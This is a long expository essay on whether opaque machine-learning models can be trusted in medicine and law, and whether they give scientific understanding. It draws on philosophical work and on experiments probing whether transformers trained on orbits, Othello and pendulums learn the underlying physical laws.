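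Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, look at the disagreement from the doctor's position. They accept that people can test whether a model is reliable and fair without knowing how it works. But suppose a doctor favors one treatment and a very accurate black box recommends another. If she follows her own judgment, she knowingly chooses what is probably the worse option. If she follows the model, she acts against her own conclusion without learning what was wrong with it. A transparent model might show her, for example, that it used the patient's ethnicity, and so lead her to a genetic risk she had overlooked. She could also notice when the model had made such a connection by mistake.

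The doctor's discomfort seems a weak reason to give a patient the treatment that is less likely to work. The chance to learn is a better reason, since she will treat many more patients. Lim and colleagues claim only that learning should count for something when a hospital weighs transparency against accuracy. They also cite a study in which explanations failed to improve doctors' decisions because the doctors didn't understand what the explanations implied.

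Computational reliabilists have responded by treating the doctor and the model as a single process and asking whether that process is reliable. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, focus on complementarity, where a person and a model together make fewer errors than either would alone. To achieve this in the example, the doctor and the opaque model together would have to be right more than 90% of the time, so the doctor would have to settle over 69% of the disagreements correctly. Ferrario and colleagues count a record of such results as one sign of reliability among others. They acknowledge that researchers have found complementarity hard to achieve, and that people can measure it only after they know the right answers. A finding of complementarity also doesn't show how large the improvement was or how much of the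 doctor's time it took.

So the theory can accommodate the objection, but only with a stricter testing requirement. A hospital that wants to rely on an opaque model has to test it with the doctors who will use it, and a high score for the model alone isn't enough.

### Models that change after approval

The usual remedy for distribution shift is to update the model with new data, but the updated model is no longer the one that passed the tests. The hospital can test it again, though Hatherley argues that even a successful retest leaves something out.

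Suppose the old version of a model was right in 90% of cases and the new one is right in 92%. Researchers measure the compatibility of an update by the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. If this is 95%, the new version gets 4.5% of all cases wrong that the old one got right (5% of 90%), and gets 6.5% right that the old one got wrong. Patients benefit on average, but a doctor who has learned from experience when to trust the model will now trust it in the 4.5% of cases where it has become wrong.

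Hatherley cites experiments by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which updates to a model disrupted people's sense of when to rely on it, and the combined performance of people and model dropped sharply until the people adjusted. Updates can also make copies of the same model diverge. If two hospitals each update their copy with data from their own patients, a doctor who works at both may enter the same symptoms and get different diagnoses.

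Hatherley calls the underlying problem update opacity, meaning that experts can't say why the new version gives a different output from the old one for the same input. He considers the objection that human experts also change their minds, and that doctors often don't know why an official guideline has changed. He answers that people can ask an expert for the reasons, and that a model may affect millions of decisions at once.

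Developers can reduce the disruption by choosing updates with high compatibility, and they can tell users which kinds of cases have changed. A hospital could refuse updates, but its model would gradually fall out of date. Although readable models need updates too, an engineer can compare the old and new curves of an additive model and see, for example, that the predicted risk for patients over 80 has gone up.

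### What people are owed when a model decides about them

An applicant whom a bank refuses a loan may object even if the bank's model gives good results overall. A model that is right 95% of the time may still be wrong about this applicant, who would like a chance to show it.

Huang and Grote distinguish three purposes of explanations. Justification concerns whether an organization should use the model at all, and it depends partly on the model's overall reliability, which experts can establish without knowing how it works internally. Recourse means that a person can learn what to change to get a better decision next time. Contestability means that a person has enough information to demand that the organization revoke its decision. A model's track record can help justify using it, but doesn't help an applicant who suspects a mistake in her own case.

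Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that have serious effects on people. Where it allows such decisions, people usually have the right to have a human intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the decision.

On February 27, 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) what explanation people can demand of an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles that the credit company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how different data would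 have led to a different result. If the credit company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, even if the decision wasn't fully automated. The right covers decisions that seriously affect people and are based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education and lending. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies this right from August 2, 2026. But the right depends on which systems count as high-risk, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for those systems until as late as December 2027. Anyone who wants to use Article 86 therefore also has to check the current timetable for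 those rules.

Neither the ruling nor Article 86 bans opaque models. The Court suggested an answer close to what researchers call a counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have received the loan if your income had been 5,000 dollars higher". A program can find such statements by trying different inputs, without anyone understanding the model.

Huang and Grote doubt that these explanations are enough for contesting a decision, especially when the error lies in the data. Suppose the bank's records wrongly show that the applicant once failed to repay a loan. The statement about her income describes the model accurately but doesn't reveal the false entry. She may spend a year trying to earn more when she should have demanded a correction. Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of changes they choose themselves. The applicant could then ask what the model would have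 decided if she had repaid all her loans, and discover that the bank has her recorded as having failed to repay one.

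## Whether an opaque model can give scientific understanding

An applicant refused a loan wants to know why the model decided against her. Scientists more often want to know why the world behaves as it does, and they may learn nothing about that from a model that predicts well.

In 1766 the German astronomer Johann Titius published a rule for the distances of the planets from the Sun, which Johann Bode later made famous. In units of the Earth's distance, it is

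distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

where n is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. Mercury gets 0.4 alone.

| Body | Rule | Actual distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| Ceres (found 1801) | 2.8 | 2.77 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.54 |
| Uranus (found 1781) | 19.6 | 19.19 |
| Neptune (found 1846) | 38.8 | 30.07 |

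Titius knew only the six planets out to Saturn. When William Herschel discovered Uranus, its distance from the Sun was within about 2% of the next number in the series. Giuseppe Piazzi then came across Ceres, the largest asteroid, in the gap between Mars and Jupiter. So the rule had passed two tests on new cases before it put Neptune 29% too far out.

Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's theory of gravity to calculate where an unseen planet would have to be to pull Uranus off its expected path, and Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position. Neither Newton's theory nor the Titius–Bode rule, a formula for the planets' distances from the Sun, explains why the planets are spaced as they are. But Newton's theory explains why Uranus strayed, and we can also use it to work out what would happen under changed conditions. If the Sun had twice its mass, a planet at the Earth's distance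 would have to move about 1.4 times as fast to stay in a circular orbit. We can't work this out from the Titius–Bode rule because it doesn't include mass. The rule is easier to read than most models, so opacity isn't the reason for this limitation.

### What understanding requires

Philosophers disagree about the details of understanding, so Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, combines several accounts. On his list, a person who understands why something happened has:

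- an explanation, meaning an argument that leads to the event from something like a law, a cause or a mechanism, without irrelevant information
- an explanation that is correct, at least in its central respects
- good reason to accept it
- the ability to reason with it

The last condition draws on Henk de Regt and Alison Hills. De Regt thinks scientists should be able to see roughly what a theory implies without calculating exactly, and Hills adds that they should be able to handle similar cases. Someone who understands why Uranus strayed can tell that a heavier Neptune would have pulled it further off course, and that a smaller deviation would have suggested a lighter or more distant planet.

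A weaker kind, which philosophers call objectual understanding, is a grasp of how things in a subject are connected, even if only by correlation. By 1801, astronomers had gained some of this understanding from the Titius–Bode rule, without any explanation of why the planets lie where they do.

### Evidence for a link to the world

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that link uncertainty, rather than opacity, is the main obstacle to gaining understanding from neural networks. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

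She starts with a model that anyone can follow. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved a coin to the nearest empty square whenever more than 70% of its neighbors were of the other kind. After enough moves, the board was segregated. This gave a how-possibly explanation, which showed that mild preferences about neighbors could segregate a city even without institutional racism. A how-actually explanation would have to show that they did so in a real city. Limited evidence of that came only about two decades later, from studies of where people wanted to live. Studying the coins more closely, or replacing the board with a computer program, would not have supplied this evidence.

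Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. The first identifies melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs of moles. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance indicates whether it is cancerous, so she thinks the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. The network's training pictures showed mostly white skin, which limits this understanding to white patients.

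The second network, Deep Patient, learned from the medical records of about 700,000 people and predicted 78 diseases. It did surprisingly badly on diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, which makes the frequency of tests a poor indicator of who has it. This suggests that the network relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, so the link between its predictions and the diseases themselves is less certain.

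Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski trained the third on photographs from dating websites. Given five pictures each of a gay man and a straight man, it told them apart 91% of the time, and it did the same for women 83% of the time. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the link is weakest here, because the network also used grooming and the style of the pictures, which don't depend on the shape of the face.

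Since the three networks are equally opaque but offer different amounts of understanding, Sullivan concludes that something other than opacity explains the difference. Her comparison shows that evidence for the link matters, but it can't show that opacity is irrelevant, because opacity is the same in all three cases. Opacity may still reduce the understanding that each network offers.

It is also unclear how much the melanoma network adds to anyone's understanding, since doctors already knew why some moles are worrying. Sullivan anticipates this objection and answers that a model can still explain after other evidence has confirmed it, as the checkerboard does. But people can state the checkerboard's rule and see how it leads to segregation, which nobody can do for the melanoma network.

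Sullivan doesn't claim that a complete black box could give understanding. If people knew only that a model turns mixed boards into segregated ones, they would learn little about cities. She argues that researchers know more than this about neural networks, because they know how they trained them and can find out roughly which inputs matter. In a later paper, *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, she accepts a larger role for opacity, arguing that when mistakes would be more harmful, scientists need both stronger outside evidence for a model and more transparency.

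### What the network has learned

Tim Räz and Beisbart replied that people's poor understanding of neural networks does limit what they can use the networks to explain. One of Sullivan's examples is a program that computes factorials, such as 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. A climate scientist can use it without knowing which procedure it follows, but still knows what a factorial is. Nobody has a comparably short description of what a trained network computes, so people lack more than the details of its implementation.

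A network may predict well by using something that merely accompanies the cause. To rule that out, researchers have to learn which features the network uses, and so come to understand it better. Sullivan mentions a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Researchers had to discover this about the model before they could judge its link to wolves. Opacity can therefore cause link uncertainty, which is a serious problem for the claim that only link uncertainty matters.

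Beisbart adds that the link between a model and its subject can be well supported while an explanation is still missing. Strong evidence that a network tracks the correlations in its subject reduces link uncertainty but doesn't show whether the network contains a law, a cause or a mechanism.

Florian Boge goes further and regards these models as instruments that predict without explaining. In the equation for a mass swinging on a spring, one parameter stands for friction and another for the frequency of the swing. The builders of a network interpret its inputs and outputs but give its weights no such meaning. Boge also separates opacity about how a network learns from opacity about what it has learned from the data. Large computer simulations share the first kind because they are complex. He thinks the second is special to networks, since the programmers of a simulation write the ideas they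 already have about its subject into the code.

Physicists have sometimes found out what a network learned. Spencer Chang and colleagues trained networks to recognize signs of a hypothetical particle in simulated collisions. They then adjusted the data so that one chosen quantity, such as the particle's reconstructed mass, no longer carried any information. In one version of the problem, the network could then no longer recognize the particle. In another, it still did better than guessing until they also removed a quantity related to the angles at which the debris flew out.

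They could do this because they already knew which quantities to try. Boge worries that in a genuine discovery, a network may pick out a pattern that nobody has a concept for. This difficulty is real but need not be permanent. Michael Faraday, for example, took about two decades to develop the concept of magnetic lines of force from experiments that no existing theory covered.

### Networks as models of the brain

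Neuroscientists can test these claims directly because they use neural networks as models of the brain. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta has argued that neuroscientists face a trade-off between accurate prediction and understanding. An older model estimates the direction of a monkey's arm movement with a simple formula, which adds up the neurons' preferred directions, weighted by how active each neuron is. Neural networks predict the movement better, but their equations are too long for anyone to grasp intuitively.

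Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, answer that Chirimuuta confuses understanding a model with understanding the brain through the model. In their example, five factors determine some behavior. Bob's model adds up two of them, and he understands it perfectly. Alice's model gives the first four factors weights of 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and she always forgets about the fifth.

Suppose that Alice's weights are right, that the fifth factor should have a weight of 0.1 and that every factor equals 10. The correct answer is 27, Alice gets 26 and Bob gets 20. If the third factor rises to 20, the correct answer becomes 34 and Alice gets 33, but Bob still gets 20. Alice understands her model less well than Bob understands his, yet she can say much more about the behavior, including what happens when conditions change.

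The example disproves the idea that the easiest model to understand always gives the most understanding. But Alice's inputs correspond to the real factors, and she can write down her formula. Someone who has just trained a network may have neither advantage. Crook and Kästner recognize this and distinguish an explanation that is complicated from one that nobody has yet extracted. They hope that researchers will extract explanations by studying the insides of networks. A group around Chris Olah has done this for part of a network that classifies images. They found that more than 50,000 parameters carry out a simple method for detecting curves, which a few sentences can describe, and then rebuilt that part by hand. This also counts against Boge, because it shows that people can sometimes find a meaning in weights to which nobody had assigned one.

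Another of their cases doesn't require anyone to read the weights. Leo Kozachkov and colleagues wanted to know whether brief changes in the strength of connections between neurons help the brain hold things in working memory. They trained networks with and without such changes to remember items over a delay. Both kinds coped with distractions, but the networks with the changes got worse more gradually as they lost connections, and their activity was more like that of a monkey's prefrontal cortex. Because the researchers had designed the difference between the two kinds of network, they could learn from it even though the trained weights remained opaque. The result supports a hypothesis about the brain that experiments on animals can test further.

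Similar performance is weaker evidence, because networks that recognize objects about as well as people have often relied on texture, whereas people rely mainly on shape.

### From the model to its subject

Scientists often apply a post hoc explanation to an opaque model and treat the result as insight into nature. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this step needs more support than it usually gets. Researchers can check that the model's predictions match what happens and that the explanation matches the model, but neither check shows that the model computes its predictions in the way nature produces the outcome.

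They illustrate this with networks that Alex DeGrave and colleagues trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images but lost about half of their performance at new hospitals. Saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on the letters marking the left or right side of the body, and swapping these letters between images confirmed it. The letters were informative because the sick and healthy patients' images came from different sources, which used different markings. The maps correctly showed what the networks relied on, but they highlighted the letters in the same way as cloudy patches in the lungs. People needed to know something about lungs and hospitals to tell which of the two was a sign of disease.

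Suppose that at every hospital, sick patients lie differently from healthy ones during an X-ray. A network that uses posture to detect illness would then pass every test on ordinary patients. To discover that it relies on posture, researchers would need an unusual case, such as a sick patient positioned like a healthy one, and they would think to create one only if they already suspected the problem.

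Oh and Jin argue that even a model that agreed with nature on every input could work differently inside, so an accurate account of how the model works could still be wrong about nature. They are right, but such a model would be far more useful for understanding than the X-ray networks. By changing its inputs, people could answer any question about how the outcome depends on them. They would still not know what would happen if someone interfered with a step between the inputs and the outcome, such as with a drug that blocks one stage of a disease. Oh and Jin allow that explanations of a model can suggest hypotheses, if scientists have independent reasons to take them seriously.

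### Forecasting the weather

Beisbart takes his main example from weather forecasting. In 2021 Jonathan Weyn and colleagues combined forecasts from 32 neural networks. The networks predicted four variables, such as the temperature near the ground, on a global grid. They received earlier values of the same variables and some information about terrain and sunlight, but almost no knowledge of how weather works. Their forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading European weather center. Later networks have outperformed conventional forecasting models.

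If such a network correctly predicts a storm, a forecaster can argue that the atmosphere was in a certain state on Monday, that the network's function turns that state into a storm on Wednesday, and that the function has a good record. This is a reason to expect a storm, but it doesn't explain what causes one. A conventional simulation also involves too many steps for anyone to follow. But its programmers built it on the Navier–Stokes equations, the laws of motion for fluids, which apply to blood and oil as well as air, so they know it contains the laws that an explanation needs. Before using a network to explain a storm, somebody would have to find out whether it contains anything like them.

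Beisbart thinks the main difficulty is that people lack a description of what the network does in terms of air, heat and water, not that it takes so many steps. Where researchers do have such a description, they have often supplied much of it themselves, which Beisbart calls "explanation in, explanation out". For example, one network recovered Newton's law of gravity from planetary orbits after its builders had given it Newton's other laws.

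Astronomers have used networks in this way to study black holes. Michael Janssen and colleagues trained a network on simulated observations and applied it to data from the Event Horizon Telescope, the group of radio telescopes that made the first images of black holes. In 2025 they reported their conclusion that the black hole at the center of our galaxy spins at close to the highest possible speed. The network finds the simulated black holes that best match the data, while the physics in the simulations explains why a fast-spinning black hole would look like this. If the simulations leave out something important, the conclusion may be wrong even if the network does perfectly on simulated tests.

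Meteorologists have also learned things by experimenting with forecasting networks. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim studied the June 2021 heat wave in the Pacific Northwest using GraphCast, a network from Google DeepMind. They kept its weights fixed and used gradient descent to adjust the estimate of the starting weather, to bring the forecast closer to what had happened. Small adjustments removed more than 90% of the error in the ten-day forecast for the region. The same adjustments improved the forecasts of a different network, Pangu-Weather, which suggests that the adjustments corrected real errors in the estimate.

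Vonich and Hakim improved GraphCast's forecasts up to about 23 days ahead, and took this as a sign that the atmosphere may be predictable for that long. That conclusion is less secure, because Tobias Selz and George Craig had found that another network, Pangu-Weather, fails to reproduce the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny disturbances that limits how far ahead forecasts can reach. If GraphCast has the same flaw, the 23 days may reflect the network rather than the atmosphere. This is a case of link uncertainty, and meteorologists discovered the problem by comparing the network with physical theory and simulations.

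Meteorologists attribute the heat wave to a persistent area of high pressure, in which air sank and warmed, and to dry soils, which left less moisture to cool the ground. A network's forecast may include the high pressure, but it doesn't explain the heat wave because it doesn't identify the high pressure as a cause.

### Predicting the shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicted many of these shapes about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them. Its developers have since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. The network compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from other species. If two amino acids tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein.

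That is good evidence about the final shape, but it doesn't explain how a chain gets there, how fast it folds or why it sometimes misfolds. To study folding, Carlos Outeiral and colleagues examined the intermediate shapes that AlphaFold 2 and several other programs produce before their final prediction. These shapes contained some information about how proteins fold. But they were a worse guide to the folding pathway than a trivial method that used features such as chain length, and they were unrelated to measured folding speed.

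Yet a predicted shape can help explain other things. Andrea Pauli's laboratory in Vienna studied how a sperm attaches to an egg. Biologists already knew that two sperm proteins, Izumo1 and Spaca6, were necessary. In 2024 the laboratory and its collaborators reported that AlphaFold had predicted that these two form a complex with a third protein, Tmem81. The researchers then found that male zebrafish and mice without Tmem81 were infertile. Further experiments supported the idea that in fish the three proteins together form a binding site for a protein on the egg.

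The resulting explanation is about proteins and how they fit together, not AlphaFold's weights, and it would be just as good if someone had guessed the complex. AlphaFold helped people find the explanation but isn't part of it. Duede (2022) defends the use of opaque models in science on this basis. He distinguishes how scientists arrive at a claim from how they justify it, and argues that an opaque network can still lead them to a claim that they can justify in other ways. Beisbart agrees that networks are useful for discovery, but doubts that a network that predicts an event also gives its users an explanation of it.

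The defense is weaker where nobody does the experiments. For most of the 200 million predicted shapes, biologists rely on AlphaFold's record and each prediction's confidence score. These may well justify believing the prediction, as computational reliabilists would argue, but they don't explain the shape.

### Which questions scientists ask

Opaque models may also affect which questions scientists try to answer. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) discusses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's fear that machine learning will push people out of the center of science. Ratti says scientists control a tool to the extent that they can establish whether it meets their field's standards and trace how it produces its results.

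He finds that the loss of control depends on the goal. Biologists who study cancer genetics want to know how genes and proteins interact to produce a tumor. Large models don't help much here, because nobody can translate the relations among thousands of inputs into a mechanism. But biologists also want to sort tumors into types. They can check a model's classification against clinical and laboratory measurements, so they can judge it despite the model's opacity. People also choose the data, the measure of success and the balance between different kinds of error, all of which shape the model.

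But Ratti thinks the tools also influence biologists' goals. Biologists who adopt them will tend to pursue the goals they serve well, and so may do more classification and prediction and less research into mechanisms. He argues this from the nature of the tools, without measuring how biologists' work has changed, so the size of the effect is unknown. Pauli's laboratory, at least, used AlphaFold's prediction to begin a search for a mechanism, and went on to breed fish and mice without the protein.

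## Experiments on whether good predictors learn the underlying law

It is hard to tell whether a network has found the law behind its data when nobody knows that law. Researchers have therefore trained networks on data from known laws, such as Newton's law of gravity, and looked for those laws in the results.

Early in the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. This was enough to predict where a planet would be. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the Sun and the planet:

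force = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The law also applies to tides and falling apples, which Kepler's ellipses don't describe. A network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler's ellipses do may or may not have learned Newton's law.

### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. The network saw the planets' positions at regular intervals and learned to predict the next ones. It had 109 million parameters, and its training data contained 20 billion tokens, the units into which a transformer's input is divided. Most tokens represented one of 7,000 narrow ranges of a coordinate.

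On new solar systems, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. R² is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the variance of the true values, so a perfect predictor scores 1. Planets move little between observations, so simply repeating the last position would already score about 0.998, with variance measured around each orbit's average position. But the network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than this baseline's, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting 100 steps ahead.

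Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to output forces. In one test they supplied the true force at 1% of the points on each planet's path in our solar system, and the network's predictions for the other points were poor. In another test they fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then used symbolic regression to search for a short formula linking its predictions to the masses and the distance. They repeated the search on five samples of 1,000 predictions and got five different formulas. In one, the force is proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance, and in another it is proportional to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

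A comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, and based each prediction on the two most similar training cases. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from this model's predictions in all five samples, so the method could find the law when the predictions followed it.

The five formulas all describe the predictions of one fine-tuned network and are not five laws stored in it. When no short formula fits the predictions, a search that must return one will probably return a different, poorly fitting formula for each sample. The result shows that the predicted forces follow no simple law.

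The force on a planet much lighter than its star can't be worked out from its path alone, because the path is almost the same whatever the planet's mass. This could make the task unfair, but Vafa and colleagues allowed for it. In the test on our solar system, they rescaled the forces so that the largest on each planet was 1, which removes the planet's mass. In the test with simulated systems, the training data included two true forces from every system used for testing, so the network only had to learn how the force changes with distance. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and the search then returned m₁/eʳ, which is simpler but still wrong.

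The training data make the failure less surprising. The simulated planets did not attract one another, so their orbits were practically perfect ellipses. A network that continues ellipses would predict every held-out orbit as accurately as one that computes forces, and the training loss did not favor computing forces. The two networks would differ only on new kinds of question. For example, if a star suddenly lost more than half its mass, Newton's law implies that a planet on a circular orbit would escape, but a network that continued the old ellipse would predict that it stayed in orbit.

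This one counterexample refutes the general claim that accurate predictors learn the underlying law, but it doesn't show that networks never learn laws. Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models from 2025 a few of the true force values from each orbit and asked for the rest. The results were mostly poor, but the prompt didn't say that the values were forces.

### The inductive bias probe

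Vafa and colleagues also wanted a test that didn't depend on one chosen quantity. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that every learning method is biased toward some functions over others. Their inductive bias probe is meant to reveal a network's biases from what it does with very few examples. A network that has learned how a system works should treat two inputs alike whenever they leave the system in the same state.

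One test system is a walker on a line with five positions. The walker starts at position 1 and at each step moves right (R), moves left (L) or stays (S). The network receives only the moves as input.

| Moves | Final position | Number of R's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R R L | 2 | 2 |
| R S S | 2 | 1 |
| R R S | 3 | 2 |

A network that keeps track of the position should treat R R L and R S S alike and R R S differently. One that merely counts R's would instead group R R L with R R S. The probe works as follows:

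1. Give every position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the network on 100 sequences of moves, each labeled according to its final position.
3. Record the labels that the network predicts for new sequences.
4. Return to the original network and repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.
5. Check how often pairs of sequences received the same label.

Sequences that end at the same position should always get the same label, and sequences that end at different positions should get matching labels only about as often as random labels match. Vafa and colleagues report one score for each requirement, scaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both scores are needed because a network that gives every sequence the same label would score perfectly on the first requirement but fail the second completely.

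All the networks trained on the five-position line predicted only legal moves. Yet the transformer scored just 0.48 for treating identical positions alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

For the orbits, the labels were random linear functions of the planet's true state, and the transformer was compared with a model given that state. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

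### Othello

In the board game Othello, players place discs and flip their opponent's. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so the probe can check whether a network that sees only the moves treats those sequences alike. The transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time, but its probe scores were 0.70 and 0.62.

Vafa and colleagues found that the network tended to group boards by which moves they allow, which makes sense for a network trained only to predict the next move. Its score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when the boards allowed the same moves and 0.63 when they didn't. Networks fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often produced boards with some discs wrong but the right set of legal moves.

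But the Othello scores are hard to interpret, because a transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, at least as good as the trained one's scores. Training on the game still taught the network something about the board. After fine-tuning, the trained transformer identified which color had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the untrained one.

Vafa and colleagues write that networks with better probe scores do better on such new tasks, but they report the correlations without a sign. In their published scores, the correlation between combined score and accuracy is negative across the ten trained and untrained networks, though much of this is due to one untrained network with an extreme score. The Othello scores are therefore much weaker evidence than the force predictions.

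Other research on Othello suggests that networks do track the board. OthelloGPT is a transformer trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues could read each square from the network's internal state with more than 99% accuracy, and editing that state changed its moves. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the probability OthelloGPT gives to illegal moves stays low, although it rises to about 7% near the end of a game.

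Training data also matters. According to Cao and colleagues, an earlier study by Vafa's group found that a network trained on championship games would predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small share of the network's moves with other legal ones, it mostly produced invalid games.

These findings are compatible, because a network may use the board to choose its next move and still rely on something else when learning a new task from 100 examples.

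### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit transformer had not learned about forces. They identified three design choices and changed them one at a time.

The first was the use of tokens for coordinates. Each of the 7,000 ranges spanned about 0.014 of the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and training started with an unrelated random list of numbers for each one, so the network had to learn from data that neighboring ranges are close together. To test whether it had, Liu and colleagues used a linear probe, which looks for a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers that matches a known quantity. The best match between the tokens and their true coordinates had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a few blurred clouds.

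In smaller experiments with sine waves, they found that the unexplained part followed a simple rule:

1 − R² ≈ constant × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of ranges and D the amount of training data. Halving the number of ranges therefore shrinks the unexplained part by a factor of about 2.5, while doubling the data shrinks it by about 2.2. They call the poor map a "deal breaker" for learning gravity, which seems too strong, since the network predicted positions very accurately and may have stored them in a form that a linear probe can't find.

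Feeding in the coordinates as plain numbers avoids the problem but makes long predictions unstable. To predict many steps ahead, a network has to use its own predictions as input, and small errors grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to handle imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, plain numbers gave better predictions than tokens at every amount of data they tried. Vafa and colleagues had found tokens better, possibly because they did not add noise.

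The network still didn't represent forces precisely until Liu and colleagues shortened its context, the number of past positions it can use. Newton's law requires only two. If positions are measured from the sun, then for a short time step Δt,

next ≈ 2 × current − previous − Δt² × GM × current / r³

where M is the sun's mass. Their simulations used GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2. Suppose a planet on a circle of radius 1 is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.980, −0.199) one step ago. The formula puts it next at (2 − 0.980 − 0.040, 0.199), or (0.980, 0.199), which is right to three decimal places. A network with 100 past positions has another option, which is to fit an ellipse to all of them and continue the curve.

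Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for both kinds of quantity:

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape and orientation of the ellipse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The networks with a long context also predicted more accurately, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing between the networks by test error would have picked the one that fits ellipses. This weakens the defense of opaque models more than equal accuracy would have, at least if the aim is to discover laws.

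The reply shows that the failure doesn't lie in transformers as such, and that the outcome depends on design choices. But Liu and colleagues chose a context of two because they knew the form of Newton's law. They could answer that physical laws in general depend on the immediate past, so a short context assumes little about gravity. A context of two does, however, assume that the star's mass is fixed, as it was in their simulations. Vafa and colleagues varied the stars' masses, which two positions can't reveal.

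They also knew to look for a force. They acknowledge that a linear probe can find only what someone has already thought to look for. An astronomer before Newton with the same network would have had good predictions but no reason to search the network for a quantity that depends on 1/r².

### Information that a network doesn't use

A linear probe can show that a network contains some information, but it can't show that the network's predictions depend on that information. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the force is a function of the planet's current position, which the network receives as input, so a probe might easily find traces of the force even if the network doesn't use them to make predictions.

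*The Objective Decides* (Liao and Cao, 2026) shows that a network can encode a physical quantity without using it to make its predictions. Liao and Cao trained a network to predict a pendulum's next state from its current state, and a linear probe recovered the pendulum's energy from the network's internal state with an R² of 1.00. They then replaced the energy signal inside the network with the signal from a different swing. If the network used the energy, its prediction should have shifted to match the change in energy, but the correlation between the two changes was −0.01. When they trained a new output on the same internal state to give the highest point of the swing, the correlation was 0.97.

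The same pattern appeared in a simulated planetary system and in Poseidon-B, a network with 158 million parameters that predicts fluid flow. A probe recovered the fluid's kinetic energy with an R² of 0.92, but swapping that quantity hardly affected the prediction.

This doesn't refute Liu and colleagues, because a network given a pendulum's angle and speed can predict its motion without the energy, whereas a calculation by Newton's method needs the force. But it means somebody should swap the forces in their networks before concluding that the networks use them.

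The distinction also matters for distribution shift. Liao and Cao compared 12 networks on a task that also had a shortcut solution. Probes found the relevant quantity in all 12 with an R² of 1.00, but the swapping test distinguished the six networks that relied on the shortcut from the six that did not. On new cases where the shortcut no longer worked, the networks that relied on it were right only 14% of the time, while the others were always right.

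### Springs and pendulums

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, combined probes with interventions to study a mass on a frictionless spring. They trained 25 small transformers to predict its next position x′ and velocity v′ from earlier ones. The exact solution is

x′ = x cos(ωt) + (v/ω) sin(ωt)

v′ = v cos(ωt) − ωx sin(ωt)

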